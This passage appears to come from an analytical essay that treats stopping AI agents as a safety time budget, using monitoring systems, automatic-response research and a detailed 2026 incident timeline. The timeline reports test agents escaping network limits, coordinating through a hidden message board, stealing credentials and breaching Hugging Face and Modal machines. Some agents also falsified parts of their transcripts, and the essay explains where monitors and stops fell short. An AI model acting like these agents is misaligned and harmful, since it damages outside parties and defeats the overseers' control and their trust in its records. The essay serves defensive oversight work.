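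OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a faster system. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. They pass possible problems to increasingly powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

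The two targets add up to an hour, but the hour starts when the system flags the activity. The full handling time also includes the delay between the harmful action and the flag, the time the pause takes to work, and any reversal. If the classifiers respond within seconds and the pause is quick, the total is a little over an hour. That would be fast enough for the three-day code freeze in the previous section's table, but not for email that leaves after ten minutes. If the classifiers miss the activity, the targets have no effect, so the system's diagnostic coverage matters as much as its speed.

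The rule for severe alerts sensibly calls for a pause when there is uncertainty, since people often hesitate to stop expensive work on incomplete evidence. But the teams still have to carry out the pause. If nobody answers the page at night, or each of the three teams assumes another is dealing with it, the activity continues. Carlucci and colleagues list this kind of diffused responsibility among their causes of missing stop commands. A pause that took effect automatically after 30 minutes would avoid the problem.

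OpenAI estimates that the monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though this varies widely between workloads. It requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools. For the more capable Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

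OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), an update from 29 October, describes a system made up of activation probes, a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation, and a human response. Each added layer can filter out false alarms but also uses up part of the deadline, as repeated checks do in a car. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and these tests could also be used to time each layer. For the later steps, OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, announced on 9 November.

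### Automatic responses in seconds

Software can shorten the chain by responding to faults as well as detecting them. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system in which developers write rules in ordinary language. Each rule specifies which tool triggers it, what counts as an incident, and how to respond. For example, a rule may check whether the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder and, if so, have the agent delete the copy. After the repair, the system ends the task and writes a new rule that blocks similar plans in future.

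Xiao and colleagues tested three kinds of agent, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5:

| Agent | Check | Response | Writing the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 6.9 s | 10.5 s | 49.3 s |
| Handles objects in a simulated home | 8.6 s | 22.2 s | 94.0 s |
| Uses a web browser | 11.7 s | 25.9 s | 36.3 s |

Detection and response together take about 17 to 38 seconds, far less than any process that waits for a person. But these are typical times, and a safety budget must use the longest ones. Detection and response also start only after the step is over. In 18 of the 25 risk categories for the coding agent, including deleting sensitive files and posting them online, Xiao and colleagues treat the harm as irreversible and do not attempt a repair. For these harms, AIR protects only against the next attempt, by adding the new rule.

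For the agent in the simulated home, AIR detected all 143 incidents and repaired 134 of them. But the agent itself judges whether it has caused an incident and carries out the repair. Process engineers would not count this as an independent layer of protection, any more than they would an operator correcting their own mistake. Xiao and colleagues suggest passing cases to a person or a second check when the agent is unsure, which would help in those cases but would miss the ones where the agent is confident and wrong.

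A radio experiment shows how to combine a slow, careful response with a fast, crude one. In *Agentic RDZ*, Nguyen, Gemmi and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to manage a zone where researchers can test transmitters on frequencies that others already use. The experiment had to avoid interfering with an emulated satellite ground station. In ten trials, the team changed the transmitter's settings to raise its interference above the limit.

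The agents worked out the cause and proposed ways to fix it. An ordinary program chose the least disruptive fix, and another checked that it would keep the interference within the limit. In one representative trial, the interference fell from 6.75 times the limit to about half the limit. The median times for detection, decision, action and verification add up to 73.74 seconds. Some trials would have taken longer, so even 80 seconds would not be a safe deadline for this loop.

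Protection came from a reflex separate from the agents, with no language model, that compared the interference with the limit every 100 milliseconds and could block part of the signal immediately. Its design deadline was 200 milliseconds, about 1/370 the length of the agents' loop. Nguyen and colleagues measured the reflex's computation at 0.14 milliseconds, but the full response time also depends on how quickly the sensor delivers readings.

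The agents were still useful, because their solution preserved 76% of the experiment's data capacity, whereas shutting the experiment down would have preserved none. With the reflex in place, the researchers lose some of their experiment if an agent is slow, but the ground station is not endangered. This design is difficult to copy because the reflex needs something simple to measure, such as interference, which can be checked against a numerical limit. Deciding whether an email discloses a trade secret takes judgement, so a reflex for email would have to rely on a rough substitute, such as freezing all messages to unfamiliar addresses.

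### Deciding when to interrupt

The chain so far assumes that reviewers will recognize a problem when they see it. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026) tested this with a record of an AI agent fixing a bug in an astronomy program. The agent took 56 actions, struggled for a long stretch and eventually succeeded. Three trained annotators, working independently with the same instructions, marked where someone should have told the agent to pause, consider alternatives or explain what was unclear.

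The three annotators flagged 8, 6 and 15 of the 56 actions. All three never flagged the same action, and only six actions were flagged by two of them. Their agreement on where to interrupt scored 0.047, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They agreed little better on what kind of interruption was needed. One annotator had initially flagged 53 actions and had to start again with clearer instructions.

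A company that paused the agent whenever any reviewer objected would have interrupted it at 23 of the 56 actions. Requiring two reviewers to object would have reduced that to six, and requiring all three would have reduced it to zero. In a car, requiring more failed checks delays the response to a real fault by a few milliseconds, but with reviewers like these, requiring more votes could prevent any response.

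Automated judges did not solve the problem. A small language model never recommended an interruption. A larger one from the same developer recommended almost none when it was given only the agent's last three thoughts, and many more when it was given the whole run up to that point. Processing the whole run takes more compute, so a monitor that uses little enough compute to check every action may lack the context to judge it.

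Three people and one debugging session are too few to show how reviewers behave in general. The agent was also wasting effort more than doing harm, and reviewers would probably agree much more readily that an agent should not delete a customer database. Still, the result is a good reason to start the deadline from an event that a program can check, and to decide in advance which events require a stop. Otherwise, reviewers may use up the available time debating whether anything is wrong.

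### What the remedies cost

When detection, review and stopping together take longer than the deadline allows, overseers can check actions before they happen, slow the agent down, hold its output, take away permissions, or stop it by default when there is an alert. The table applies each remedy to the agent that sends six emails a minute, again with invented figures.

| Remedy | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
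| Check each email for 10 seconds before it goes to the server | A recognised problem never reaches the queue | The agent sends half as many emails |
| Limit the agent to one email a minute | About 20 emails leave instead of 120 | The agent sends a sixth as many emails |
| Hold email for 60 minutes instead of 10 | The 30-minute chain passes | Every email arrives an hour late |
| Allow only addresses inside the company | No email reaches an outsider directly | The agent cannot write to customers |
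| Freeze the queue at every alert | The handling time falls to 4 minutes | False alarms delay legitimate email |

Slowing the agent down does not prevent the first email, which still goes out after ten minutes. It helps more when the harm takes many steps, but makes no difference when a single command is enough to cause it.

SC-6b allows either slowing the agent or holding its output, but holding works by itself only if reviewers can keep up on average. Suppose an agent submits 40 code changes an hour and the reviewers clear 30. After eight hours, 80 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait 2 hours and 40 minutes. The backlog keeps growing until the company slows the agent, hires reviewers or starts approving changes without reading them properly, and the last of these can most easily happen without anyone deciding on it.

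Of these remedies, only checking actions before they run can let an agent keep a permission that could cause immediate, irreversible harm. At AIR's speeds, the 200 commands an hour in the previous section's example would take 23 to 39 minutes to check instead of 100. AIR's checks, which come after each step, made harmless tasks take 40% longer for the browser agent and 44% longer for the agent in the simulated home. Xiao and colleagues suggest checking code only when it contains something risky, such as a command to delete files, or running a smaller, faster model alongside the agent.

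Narrower permissions work without anyone having to react in time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview from November, includes sandboxing, which confines what a model can reach, and safeguards that block actions. But narrower permissions also stop the agent from doing some of its work. People who need that work done will ask for exceptions, and the permissions will slowly widen unless someone later removes those exceptions.

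A default stop depends on accurate alerts. AIR raised no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.5%, which would mean 35 mistaken stops a day at 1,000 tasks a day. Carlucci and colleagues point out that mistaken stops erode trust, making people less willing to order or obey the next one. A default stop therefore best suits rare and severe alerts, which is where OpenAI uses it.

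### When stopping is itself unsafe

The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), includes interruptibility among ten principles for managing AI agents. It also lists the ability to intervene while an agent is running as a priority for further research. Intervening is difficult partly because halting an agent does not always leave things in a safe state.

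If an agent in a home puts a fork in a microwave and switches it on, halting the agent leaves the microwave running. The safe response is to switch the microwave off and remove the fork, which is why AIR repairs the situation before it ends the task. This takes longer than halting the agent, and the deadline has to allow for the extra time.

Software tasks also have moments when stopping is dangerous. Carlucci and colleagues describe a stop that interrupts an operation between its destructive and constructive parts. For example, if an agent deleted old customer records and was stopped before writing the new ones, both sets would be lost. A terminated agent may also leave shared files locked, so that other programs cannot use them. Stops caused by false alarms carry the same dangers, so a company that stops its agents readily has more reason to make stopping safe.

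One solution is to divide the work into batches and let the agent stop only between them. If a batch takes two minutes, this can increase *R* by up to two minutes, which is acceptable when the deadline is an hour but too long when it is one minute. For many tasks, database transactions are a better solution. A database can group changes into one transaction and discard them all if it is interrupted, so the agent can stop immediately. Neither method helps if the dangerous action is part of the batch itself, so for severe alerts overseers may have to accept some corrupted data to prevent something worse.

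Some agents do work that has to continue. If an agent controls a data centre's cooling and the servers overheat 15 minutes after the agent stops, something else has to take over within that time. The replacement could be a simple controller, a person, or a weaker AI model that the company trusts more. As with emergency operation in a car, there is also a limit on how long the replacement can run safely. A weaker model that can run the cooling safely overnight may not cope with a heatwave the following week.

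Carlucci and colleagues require that the system always allow a safe shutdown or a return to an earlier state. If it loses that ability, the company has to restore it before the agent takes any further action that matters to safety. If an agent has already caused losses because nobody could shut it down, they call for cutting it off by other means, such as isolating it from the network or revoking its credentials. Each of these has its own delay. For example, a revoked permission may keep working until a credential issued earlier expires, so if credentials last an hour, revoking them may take an hour to have any effect.

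### Time limits in law

California's SB 53, a law on transparency in frontier AI, requires developers to report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. They must also assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight, and produce summaries every quarter. None of these requirements limits how long a developer may take to stop an agent, so a company could take a week to intervene and still file its report on time.

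The EU's AI Act comes closer to functional safety. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state, but it does not specify how quickly. The Act defines high risk largely by what a system is used for, such as hiring or running critical infrastructure, so a developer's internal coding agent may not be covered.

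A single legal time limit for stopping all agents would make little sense, because an hour is soon enough when an agent is handling archived files but far too late when it is posting publicly. Carlucci and colleagues propose instead that regulators require developers to report operational figures regularly, including the time from alert to intervention, how much of the agents' activity is monitored, and the number and age of exceptions to permissions. Developers would publish only aggregated figures and give the details to an auditor in confidence, since precise information about monitoring could help an attacker. The auditor would also need the deadline for each class of action to judge whether an intervention time of, say, 40 minutes is short enough.

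## The July 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident as a time budget

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published the times of the main events, so *D*, *R* and *H* can now be based on those times instead of invented.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether they can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant them to work without internet access or contact with one another. The table follows OpenAI's technical report, except for the last recorded action, which comes from Hugging Face. All times are in UTC.

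| Time | Event | Since internet access |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet | 0 |
| 11 July, 04:38 | They obtain secret credentials from a Hugging Face server | 3 days 5 hours |
| 11 July, 16:07 | They run their own commands on a Hugging Face server | 3 days 16 hours |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action against Hugging Face | 5 days 14 hours |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security alert reaches OpenAI | 11 days 12 hours |
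| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts to stop the test runs | 11 days 18 hours |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link to Hugging Face and contains the agents | About 12 days |

If the fault is the internet access and the hazardous event is the loss of the first credentials, *H* was about three days. Detection alone took more than three times as long, so even an instant stop after the alert would have come over eight days too late.

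Twelve days is also a low estimate for the whole response, because the reaction time ends when the system reaches a safe state, not when containment begins. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved on 25 July, then found and shut down one more version from the same family on 29 July. If the safe state requires that no version of that family be running, handling the fault took 21 days.

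Detection was partly luck. The alert on 19 July concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI's own research systems, which OpenAI says played no part in the Hugging Face compromise. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face two days earlier, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the connection emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

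The agents had already affected another outsider before Hugging Face. On 9 July at 08:30, 32 hours after reaching the internet, they ran code on a computer that someone was renting from the cloud company Modal. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's account, puts their first commands there at 04:01, after only 28 hours. A deadline for stopping agents before they take control of a stranger's computer should therefore be based on an interval of at most 28 hours, because the interval has to be the shortest time in which this can happen.

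### Starting from 26 May

Agents had already reached the internet on 26 May, through the same internal server that supplied them with software packages. An internal team noticed instances of disallowed access at around that time. Starting there makes the budget far larger:

| Start | Until the first credentials | Until the alert | Until OpenAI starts stopping runs | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
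| 8 July, 00:06 | 3 days 5 hours | 11 days 12 hours | 11 days 18 hours | 8 days 13 hours |
| 26 May, 18:24 | 45 days 10 hours | 53 days 18 hours | 53 days 23 hours | 8 days 13 hours |

Counting from the earlier start makes the time available before the first credentials leaked 14 times as long, but the overrun stays the same, as it did for the reactor under its various definitions of process safety time. The budget is almost 46 days if it runs from the earlier start to the first command on a Hugging Face server instead.

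Which part of the response failed depends on the start date. If the delay is measured from 8 July, almost all of it is detection time, and the obvious remedy is a better monitor. If it is measured from 26 May, nearly all of the 54 days is reaction time, because people inside the company noticed the fault soon after it began. A better monitor would not have shortened the reaction time much. The company needed a rule for when such a sighting must stop the work, and someone with the authority to apply it.

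There is a good case for starting the clock on 8 July. OpenAI rebuilt the server on 6 July, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through it that day failed. The agents then found a different way out, which can be treated as a new fault. Similarly, if a valve sticks again a month after a technician frees it, the second failure is timed from when it sticks again.

But the rebuild removed only the route and left the cause in place. The agents still looked for ways out, and the server was still connected to the internet. OpenAI also reports that the research agents that set up a new message channel on 8 July had trained while agents had unintended internet access. The condition seen in May may therefore have helped produce the agents that caused the harm in July.

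A safety engineer would probably use both dates, for different purposes. The engineer needs the shortest credible interval to set a deadline. Agents needed only three days the second time, so 46 days would be a reckless choice. The May date is more useful for judging how the company maintained its protection. The restrictions on network access were a safety mechanism, and somebody first saw on 26 May that they did not work. A repaired server did not go into service until 6 July, about 40 days later, and agents kept running during that time. Under IEC 61508, a plant that relied on a single faulty trip for that long would have needed other measures to cover the risk.

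An investigator could choose an even earlier start, such as the first note that one agent left for others on 12 May or the first file that agents wrote to the server on 20 April. Both were early signs of trouble, but the sighting in May is a better starting point because agents had by then done something that OpenAI had specifically tried to prevent.

### 27 June: an alert without a stop

On the evening of 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning in the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

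Detection took at most 28 hours from the administrator access, and the responders' diagnosis was largely right. But nobody ordered the step that would have completed the reaction, so in ISO 26262's terms, the fault reaction time interval began on 27 June and had no end. Neither a faster alert nor a faster way of stopping runs would have made a difference.

The decision may have seemed reasonable at the time. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so some signs of an attack were to be expected during the test. To decide whether activity is harmful enough to stop, a responder has to work out how far it might go, and in June no agent was known to have broken into another company. OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts calls for a pause unless responders can show that the alert is false, which is easier to determine. The alert on 27 June was not false, so the rule would have led to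 a pause if the alert had counted as severe.

A pause is less certain to have protected Hugging Face two weeks later. Stopping one run would not have repaired the server or changed the model, but it would have given OpenAI time to do both if the investigators had realised they needed to.

OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report it published the same day says "could have" instead of "should have".

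### 5–7 July: a repair and a restart

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the package server made it unavailable. Staff restoring it on 5 July found an unauthorized administrator account and opened a security incident at 19:50. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 the next morning. Detection took nine days from the first administrator access, and happened only because the agents had overloaded the server. The reaction took under five and a half hours.

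OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came into service.

This response was quick, but the safe state did not last, as when an operator resets a trip too early. Responders had blocked the flaws they knew about, and the rebuild also wiped the agents' messages by chance. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know that the agents had a message board or understand why their communication mattered. The responders of 27 June had found the message board eight days earlier. If that finding had reached the people who approved the restart, they would have had reason to ask why agents that were supposed to work alone were cooperating, and whether they would do it again.

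A time budget doesn't cover this, because the inequality *D* + *R* < *H* applies only until the system reaches the safe state. A company that restarts its agents therefore also needs a condition for restarting them. For the package server, a sensible condition would have been that OpenAI's own testers try to get out through the rebuilt version before any agent could use it.

### The clock at Hugging Face

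Hugging Face could not see what was happening at OpenAI, so its budget starts when the agents reached its systems. Its investigators later recovered many of the agents' actions from the computer at Modal. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) counts 17,613 of them. The company's summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), dates them from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, an average of 163 actions an hour, or one every 22 seconds.

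The pace was far less even than the average suggests. In noze's daily breakdown, the agents took 1,135 actions on 10 July and 7,677 on 11 July, the busiest day, when they broke in. That day's total averages 320 actions an hour, or one every 11 seconds. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each would have needed 64 hours to review that day's actions.

These figures need some caution. *The agent was cheating on a test*, a blog post by the security company Anzenna, points out that 4,914 of the actions came before the agents had touched Hugging Face, so no alarm there could have responded to them. The total may still be an undercount, because it includes only what investigators could recover.

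The rate is also for many agents combined. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. The three researchers, from the AI evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Because so many agents were sharing what they learned, stopping any one of them would have achieved little, so the reaction time for this kind of fault has to include the time needed to stop them all.

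The table below shows how quickly the damage at Hugging Face grew. The times for control of a whole machine and of several clusters (groups of machines managed together) come from noze, and the rest from OpenAI and Hugging Face.

| Event | Time since the first credentials leaked |
|---|---|
| Agents post the credentials for other agents to use | 26 minutes |
| First command on a Hugging Face server | 11 hours 29 minutes |
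| Full control of one machine | 15 hours 15 minutes |
| Administrator access to several clusters | 18 hours 5 minutes |
| Agents copy private source code | 44 hours 12 minutes |
| Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cut off access | 57 hours 36 minutes |

From the first command, the agents took 3 hours and 46 minutes to control a whole machine and 6 hours and 36 minutes to become administrators of several clusters. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) gives 4 hours and 53 minutes for full control of a machine, which implies that the agents had a foothold about an hour before the first command OpenAI could confirm. OpenAI's figure of under 13 hours runs to a later point, when agents had also shown that they could make changes in more than one cluster.

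Each row has its own deadline. Hugging Face had to detect the agents and cut them off within 18 hours to keep them out of the clusters, but it took about 57 hours. It had 26 minutes to stop them from sharing the credentials, which would have required an automatic response.

How the 57 hours divide between detection and reaction is unclear. According to Anzenna, Hugging Face's software combined the scattered warning signs into one alert but did not raise its priority, so nobody on call received a page. Hugging Face has not published when that alert appeared. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. If that is nearly exact, it detected the attack on the afternoon of 11 July, about eight hours before the agents had free access to several clusters, and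 most of the delay was reaction. But "two days" is a round number, and a few hours either way would change the conclusion.

11 July was a Saturday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder spread over a weekend, and that serious alerts now page someone within minutes on any day of the week. A handling time measured during office hours would not have applied to this attack.

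Cutting off access protected Hugging Face but did not shut down the agents at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the runs had ended early on 12 July, for reasons they could not establish. Others continued, and agents went on to attack OpenAI's own systems until the alert on 19 July, almost six days after Hugging Face had shut them out.

### Would the new monitoring have been in time?

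OpenAI had programs that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. It now claims that the current version of these programs would have paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems".

If that is true, the page would have come by 04:38 on 10 July, at most 52.5 hours after the agents reached the internet. Adding the half hour that responders now have to rule out a false alarm gives 53 hours, against the 76.5 hours that were available. Even if stopping had taken five and a half hours, as it did on 19 July, about 18 hours would have remained. The page might still have come too late to help the renter of the computer at Modal. Protecting that computer required a page about two days before the Hugging Face breach, and "more than a day" does not establish that the page would have come that early.

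The claim would also mean that the failure was mostly one of coverage, in that OpenAI had a workable detector, or something close to one, but had not connected it to the agents that most needed it. This is plausible, because the agents described their actions so openly in their reasoning that even a simple monitor could have detected them. One agent wrote that it was "attacking third-party HF [Hugging Face] using leaked token".

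The test is much weaker evidence about the next incident. While investigating, OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour that had occurred, and it acknowledges using hindsight to do so. If the current version includes those improvements, it was tested on behaviour it had already been improved to recognise. Agents that misbehave in some other way, or write less openly about it, could take far longer to detect.

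The claim also leaves out false alarms. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these runs, where permitted and forbidden hacking can look much alike. If there were 20,000 agents and the monitor wrongly paged someone about one agent in a thousand, the team would have had to pick out the real page from among 20 false ones in a single round of tests.

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have checked the result. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and their work did not include confirming its claims. They found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its monitors read. A fast monitor is of little use if the logs it reads have been altered, so an outside review would need to test that claim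 too.

The larger doubt is how people would have responded to the page. In June, responders received a genuine alert and let the run continue. In July, they acted within hours, and the tests resumed two days later. A page on 10 July could have led to a different outcome, or to another repair and restart, with the agents back on the internet before the end of the week.

A more convincing test would run the current monitor, unchanged, on incidents its developers had not seen when they built it. OpenAI could then publish, for each incident, when the first correct page came and how many false pages came before it. Unannounced weekend drills, in which the on-call staff receive the page, would measure the reaction time.
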